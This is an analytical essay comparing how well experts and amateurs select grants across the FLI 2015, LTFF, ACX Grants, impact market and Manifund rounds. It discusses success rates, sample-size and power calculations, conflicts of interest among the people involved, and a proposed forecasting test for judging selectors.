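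Much of the money that Manifund hopes for would come from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose wealth depends on the value of those companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted mentioned an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that the large donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could hit most of the field's funders at once, and grantees could lose funding as the Future Fund's did when FTX collapsed.

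## Can these follow-ups tell amateur from expert selection?

Alexander, the LTFF's managers, Manifund's regrantors and the investors in two impact markets have all chosen projects in public. If experts choose better than amateurs, the difference might show in what became of those projects. The comparison also needs a round in which specialists chose projects by formal peer review. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, ran the first such round for AI safety, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

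| Round | Who chose | Projects | Time since the awards | Who judged the results | Delivered | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | Panel of experts | 37 | 1.5 years | Open Philanthropy, a co-funder | No count | No count |
| LTFF, 2018–2019 | Five fund managers | 23 of 28 | At least 2 years | Sempere | 48% | 26% |
| ACX, 2021 | Alexander and volunteer specialists | 40 | 3.5 years | Grantees and Alexander | 48% | 18% |
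| ACX, 2024 | Alexander and volunteer specialists | 33 | 16 months | Grantees and Alexander | 39% | 18% |
| ACX, 2025 | Alexander and volunteer specialists | 42 | – | Nobody yet | – | – |
| Future Fund, 2022 | Staff and regrantors | 262 | Under 4 months | The fund's staff | No count | No count |
| Impact market, 2023 | Investors | 18 | 6 months | Five judges | 3 of 18 made a profit | None |
| Impact market, 2024 | Investors | 12 | – | Nobody yet | – | – |
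| Manifund regrants, 2023–2026 | Individual regrantors | 201 | Up to 3 years | Manifund's staff, for 11 projects | No count | No count |

The ACX percentages come from comparing Alexander's award lists with his June 2025 update. Only the LTFF's rounds and the two older ACX cohorts have a success rate. The LTFF's rounds and the 2021 cohort are the best to compare, because both had at least two years to finish, while the 2024 cohort had only 16 months. The impact market's figure can't be compared with the others, because profit depended on the price as well as the project.

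Even the two most comparable follow-ups don't match well. Sempere asked whether a project had met expectations, while the ACX labels depend on what the award announcement promised. Sempere relied on brief web searches, whereas Alexander received written updates from most grantees. The LTFF mostly paid for research, events and training, while the ACX projects included new drugs and a ballot measure.

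The applicants differed too. Alexander funded 6% of his applicants in 2021, FLI about 12%, and the LTFF nearly a quarter in April 2019. If 40% of the projects in one pool would succeed with funding, and only 20% in another, a funder who picks at random from the first pool and a funder who doubles the odds by choosing carefully from the second will both report a 40% success rate.

### Every round mixed amateurs and experts

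Alexander made the final decisions for ACX, but in biology he relied on five advisers who agreed with one another far more than with him. He also passed the 2021 AI proposals to the LTFF. If he had first made his own choices among them, he and the fund's managers would have judged the same applications, a comparison the table lacks.

The LTFF's managers often judged work outside their own fields. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) covers the round after those that Sempere reviewed. It includes two grants on subjects outside the expertise of a specialist in AI alignment: $36,635 for Chris Chambers to promote Registered Reports, a format in which journals accept a study before anyone knows its results, and $23,000 for Lynette Bye to coach effective altruists in productivity.

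A comparison within one round avoids some of these problems. In the 2021 award list on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credited reviewers or other specialists with supporting six grants: Legal Impact for Chickens, Growth Teams, the cell-culture robot, the tap-water tests, Metaforecast and Seeds of Science. All six had delivered by 2025. He later wrote that most evaluators had also ranked oxfendazole first. That drug is still in trials, so six of the seven projects with expert support delivered, compared with 11 of the other 31 he chose (35%).

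That is the best evidence in these rounds that expert advice helped, but it isn't strong. Reviewers influenced other grants without being mentioned in the list, and three of the six successes were grants of $25,000 or less for projects that were fairly easy to finish. Sorting grants after learning their outcomes can also produce patterns that are due to chance. Manifold and Valuebase, the two most valuable companies of the round, are both outside the group that reviewers supported.

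### How much 23 grants can show

Sempere judged only 23 LTFF grants, and a different 23 of the same kind, chosen with the same skill, could easily have given a different success rate. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. It comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate, meaning the rate across a very large number of such grants, in about 95 of 100 samples. The interval is 29% to 67% for the LTFF grants (11 successes in 23) and 33% to 63% for the 2021 ACX cohort (19 in 40).

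The two observed rates are almost identical, but they are also consistent with a true difference of up to about 24 percentage points in either direction, so they don't show that the two funders were equally good. If all six LTFF grants that Sempere couldn't judge had succeeded, the interval would run from 54% to 87%, which widens the full range of plausible rates to 29% to 87%.

Researchers can calculate in advance how many grants a fair comparison would need. Suppose one selector's grants succeed 35% of the time and another's 50%. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no difference (the significance level) and should detect a real difference 80% of the time (the power). These two conditions supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the number of grants per selector:

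(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 166

A slightly more careful calculation gives about 170 grants for each selector, or 340 in all. With 23 grants on one side and 40 on the other, a test would detect this difference about one time in five. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the gap were around 35 percentage points, such as 35% against 70%. Few people would expect expert advice to make that much difference among applications that had already passed a first check.

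The three ACX rounds cover 115 projects, so ACX would need two more rounds to fill even one of the two groups. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, the LTFF paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, nearly enough to fill both groups.

#### When a few projects carry most of the value

Success rate may be the wrong measure for comparing funders. A funder who chooses only surveys and workshops might have 80% of its projects succeed but never fund one comparable to Manifold, while a funder who takes more risks might have only 30% succeed, with two comparable to Manifold among them.

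Large successes are so rare that comparing selectors on them takes far more grants. In his June 2025 update on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found only three companies among his 73 projects that had reached a value of a million dollars. That is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 11%. If one selector had a success rate of 2% and another had 4%, a test with the same standards as before would need about 1,140 grants from each to detect that twofold difference. At 40 grants a round, that is 28 or 29 rounds of ACX Grants.

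Comparing average value instead wouldn't help, because the result would depend mostly on who happened to fund the largest project.

### The peer-reviewed round of 2015

FLI announced its competition after Elon Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and a panel of experts made the final choices after two stages of review. Musk's donation provided $6 million for this round. Open Philanthropy says it added $1.186 million because promising proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded.

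Two follow-ups appeared when the projects had been running for about a year and a half. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended, but gives no success rate. The papers vary in their relevance to safety. One is on how to keep an AI agent from learning to avoid interruptions, while another, on hash functions for statistical inference, has a much less direct connection. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), programme officer Daniel Dewey judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were promising enough that the foundation might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these judgements, because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

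Those 13 projects make up 35% of the round, but that isn't the share that delivered what they set out to do. Most of the projects still had a year or more to run, and Dewey was mainly asking whether they had been worth funding. The foundation had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety and then carry on as before, which a count of papers wouldn't reveal.

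About eight of the 37 projects had ranked below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy offered its money. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That 75% is higher than any other rate in these rounds, but the 95% interval for so few projects runs from 41% to 93%, and a year's progress is an easier test than a finished result. A matching figure for the 29 or so projects above the cut-off would be more useful, but the foundation didn't publish one. If those projects had done no better, the panel's ranking would have contained little information near the cut-off.

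Dewey, who did the judging, had also helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff reviewed the update before publication. Dario Amodei, a panel member who was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now heads Anthropic, argued for sending 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four of these won grants. So even in this round, more than a tenth of the grants probably depended on one reviewer's taste.

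### What happened to the applicants who lost

None of these follow-ups tracks rejected applicants. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed writing to everyone rejected for an ACX grant to ask whether they had made progress anyway. Alexander would then learn how often he had refused a good project, as well as how often he had funded a bad one.

The answers would be useful, but they would combine the effect of the money with the effect of the selection. Suppose 48% of winners deliver and 20% of rejected applicants do. Alexander may have chosen no better than a lottery, with a grant raising any project's chance from 20% to 48%, or the grants may have changed nothing because he picked projects that were going to succeed anyway. A researcher would measure the effect of the money by comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed, since the two groups should be about equally good. To measure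 how well Alexander chooses, the researcher would compare his winners with rejected applicants who found a similar sum elsewhere.

Alexander has unintentionally created a suitable comparison group. When he announced the 2025 winners on Astral Codex Ten, he told the 612 rejected applicants that he had turned down many great ideas for incidental reasons. He couldn't evaluate some in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest over others, or ran out of money. Applicants rejected for those reasons should resemble the winners much more closely than those whose ideas he disliked. To use them for comparison, he would have to record who they were.

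Getting replies would be harder. Many grantees in the first cohort sent Alexander no update in 2025, even though they had received money. Rejected applicants would probably reply less often, and those who had succeeded would be the most willing. Outsiders can't follow up the rejected applicants from FLI's round, because Open Philanthropy says that their proposals must stay private. Even a full list of rejections would omit some strong teams that withdrew between the two stages, perhaps because FLI had steered applicants towards small budgets.

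In August 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund published a small list of applicants whom its managers had recommended for grants but didn't end up funding, because the applicants had found other money or had decided to work on something else. They can't serve as a control group, since many of them were funded elsewhere, but they show that some of the projects the fund chose could find money without it.

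#### ACX Grants ++

A public list of unfunded projects already exists for the 2021 round. About 500 applicants had let Alexander publish their proposals, but these came to some 1,500 pages, so he instead posted short descriptions written by applicants whose projects he couldn't fully fund. They appeared in two parts as ACX Grants ++, and readers could offer money, time or anything else. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *ACX Grants ++* (2022), a reading of the second part alone, lasts almost an hour and a half.

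Nobody appears to have published how these projects fared or how many found a donor. Alexander's two follow-ups don't cover them, but do include two projects from a related scheme, ACX Grants +, in which he showed applications to rich people and foundations. Both projects, Luca De Leo's start in AI safety and the typist for Saharon Shelah, delivered. Excluding them leaves 38 projects that Alexander chose himself, of which 17 (45%) delivered. Two projects are too few to show that private donors choose better, especially as nobody knows how many applications those donors saw.

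An outsider could still check a random 100 projects from the list. At two hours each, this would take 200 hours and would estimate the share that succeeded to within about 10 percentage points, if the searches found clear answers. The result would probably somewhat overstate how many would have succeeded without ACX, because these applicants got free advertising on a popular blog. Manifund offered the rejected applicants of 2024 a different second chance through its impact market, but the final buyers still haven't valued those projects.

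### The same people in several roles

A comparison of funders works best if they choose projects independently and outsiders judge the results. In these rounds, however, a few people have been grantees, funders and judges. Austin Chen, for example, won an ACX grant in 2021 as a founder of Manifold. He later invested in the 2023 impact market and served as one of its judges. His charity, Manifund, now pays out the ACX grants. In 2025 he led that work and also evaluated applications, both as a generalist and for forecasting.

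Nuño Sempere reviewed the LTFF's grants in 2021 and won $10,000 from ACX for Metaforecast later that year. In 2025 he was an ACX evaluator and received $50,000 for Sentinel, a team of forecasters who watch for coming disasters. Stuart Buck, whose Good Science Project won a grant in 2021, advised on metascience in 2025. Oliver Habryka helped choose the LTFF grants that Sempere reviewed and has advised ACX on AI.

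The overlap has innocent explanations. Few people know much about forecasting or AI safety, and someone who has run a small project on a grant can probably judge one. Sempere also wasn't yet an ACX grantee when he wrote his review. But the overlap still weakens the comparison. If the same people advise both an "amateur" and an "expert" round, both rounds will share their insights and mistakes, so any real difference between the methods will look smaller. People who judge colleagues, former funders or possible future funders also have reasons to be lenient.

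Shared advisers also reduce the information each grant provides. If each specialist recommends ten projects, and these tend slightly to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.05, the standard correction multiplies the necessary sample by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. This raises the requirement from 170 grants per selector to about 250.

In the 2025 award list on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described three ways he had handled conflicts of interest. He disclosed that two grantees, Sempere and Misha Gurevich, were evaluators and that Gurevich was a friend. An outside funder helped pay for both their grants. He also refused some other applications because the conflicts were too complicated. He didn't say whether evaluators left the discussion when a colleague's project came up. He named only two forecasting evaluators, Chen and Sempere himself.

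The outside money addresses a donor's worry that Alexander might spend other people's gifts on his friends. It doesn't show whether Sentinel was a good choice, which would require a judge with no ties to it. Refusing applications because of personal ties may exclude good projects.

Leaving out grants where the reviewer has a conflict of interest also loses information. Sempere skipped five of the 28 LTFF grants for this reason. The success rate would be 39% if those five and the six he couldn't judge all failed, and 79% if they all succeeded. A second reviewer without those conflicts could have narrowed that range.

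### A test that could answer the question

A better test would have several people judge the same applications before anyone receives money. Alexander could make forecasts without advice, a specialist in the field and an experienced grantmaker could make theirs, and a clerk could apply the rule of trusting prestigious applicants. Each would give a probability that the project, if funded, would achieve a stated result by a stated date. Nobody could change a forecast after recording it, or see the others' forecasts until all were in.

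Outsiders with no past grants from the funder and no role in the round would later decide which projects had achieved their results, without knowing who made which forecast. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecaster who gave a successful project an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04, and one who gave it 50% gets 0.25.

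Suppose half the projects have an 80% chance of success and half have 20%. A specialist who can tell them apart will have an average penalty of 0.16, while an amateur who gives every project 50% will have 0.25. A test with the usual standards would need about 56 projects to detect this difference. If the specialist can only separate 70% chances from 30% ones, the test would need about 165, which isn't a huge reduction from the 340 grants in the earlier calculation. The main advantage is that both forecasters judge the same projects, so differences in applicants, grant sizes and waiting times no longer matter.

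The funder would also need to fund some projects that the forecasters disagree about. If only projects that everyone likes get money, the outcomes can't show whose doubts were right. A lottery among the disputed applications would solve this, and the losing applications would be a proper control group. The organisers could pay both groups of applicants a small fee to report back.

At its pace in 2022 and early 2023, the LTFF would fund 165 projects in about eight months, while ACX would need four rounds. If two outsiders each spent four hours on every project at $50 an hour, the scoring would cost $66,000, or 1% of what four ACX rounds of the 2025 size would give away. Forecasters could also estimate each project's chance of becoming a very large success, but 165 projects would include too few such successes to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

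Alexander could try a crude version now. His evaluators rated many of the 2021 applications before he made the awards, and the outcomes of 31 of the 38 projects he chose are known. If he still has the ratings, he could check in an afternoon whether the projects his specialists liked best did better than the ones he liked best.
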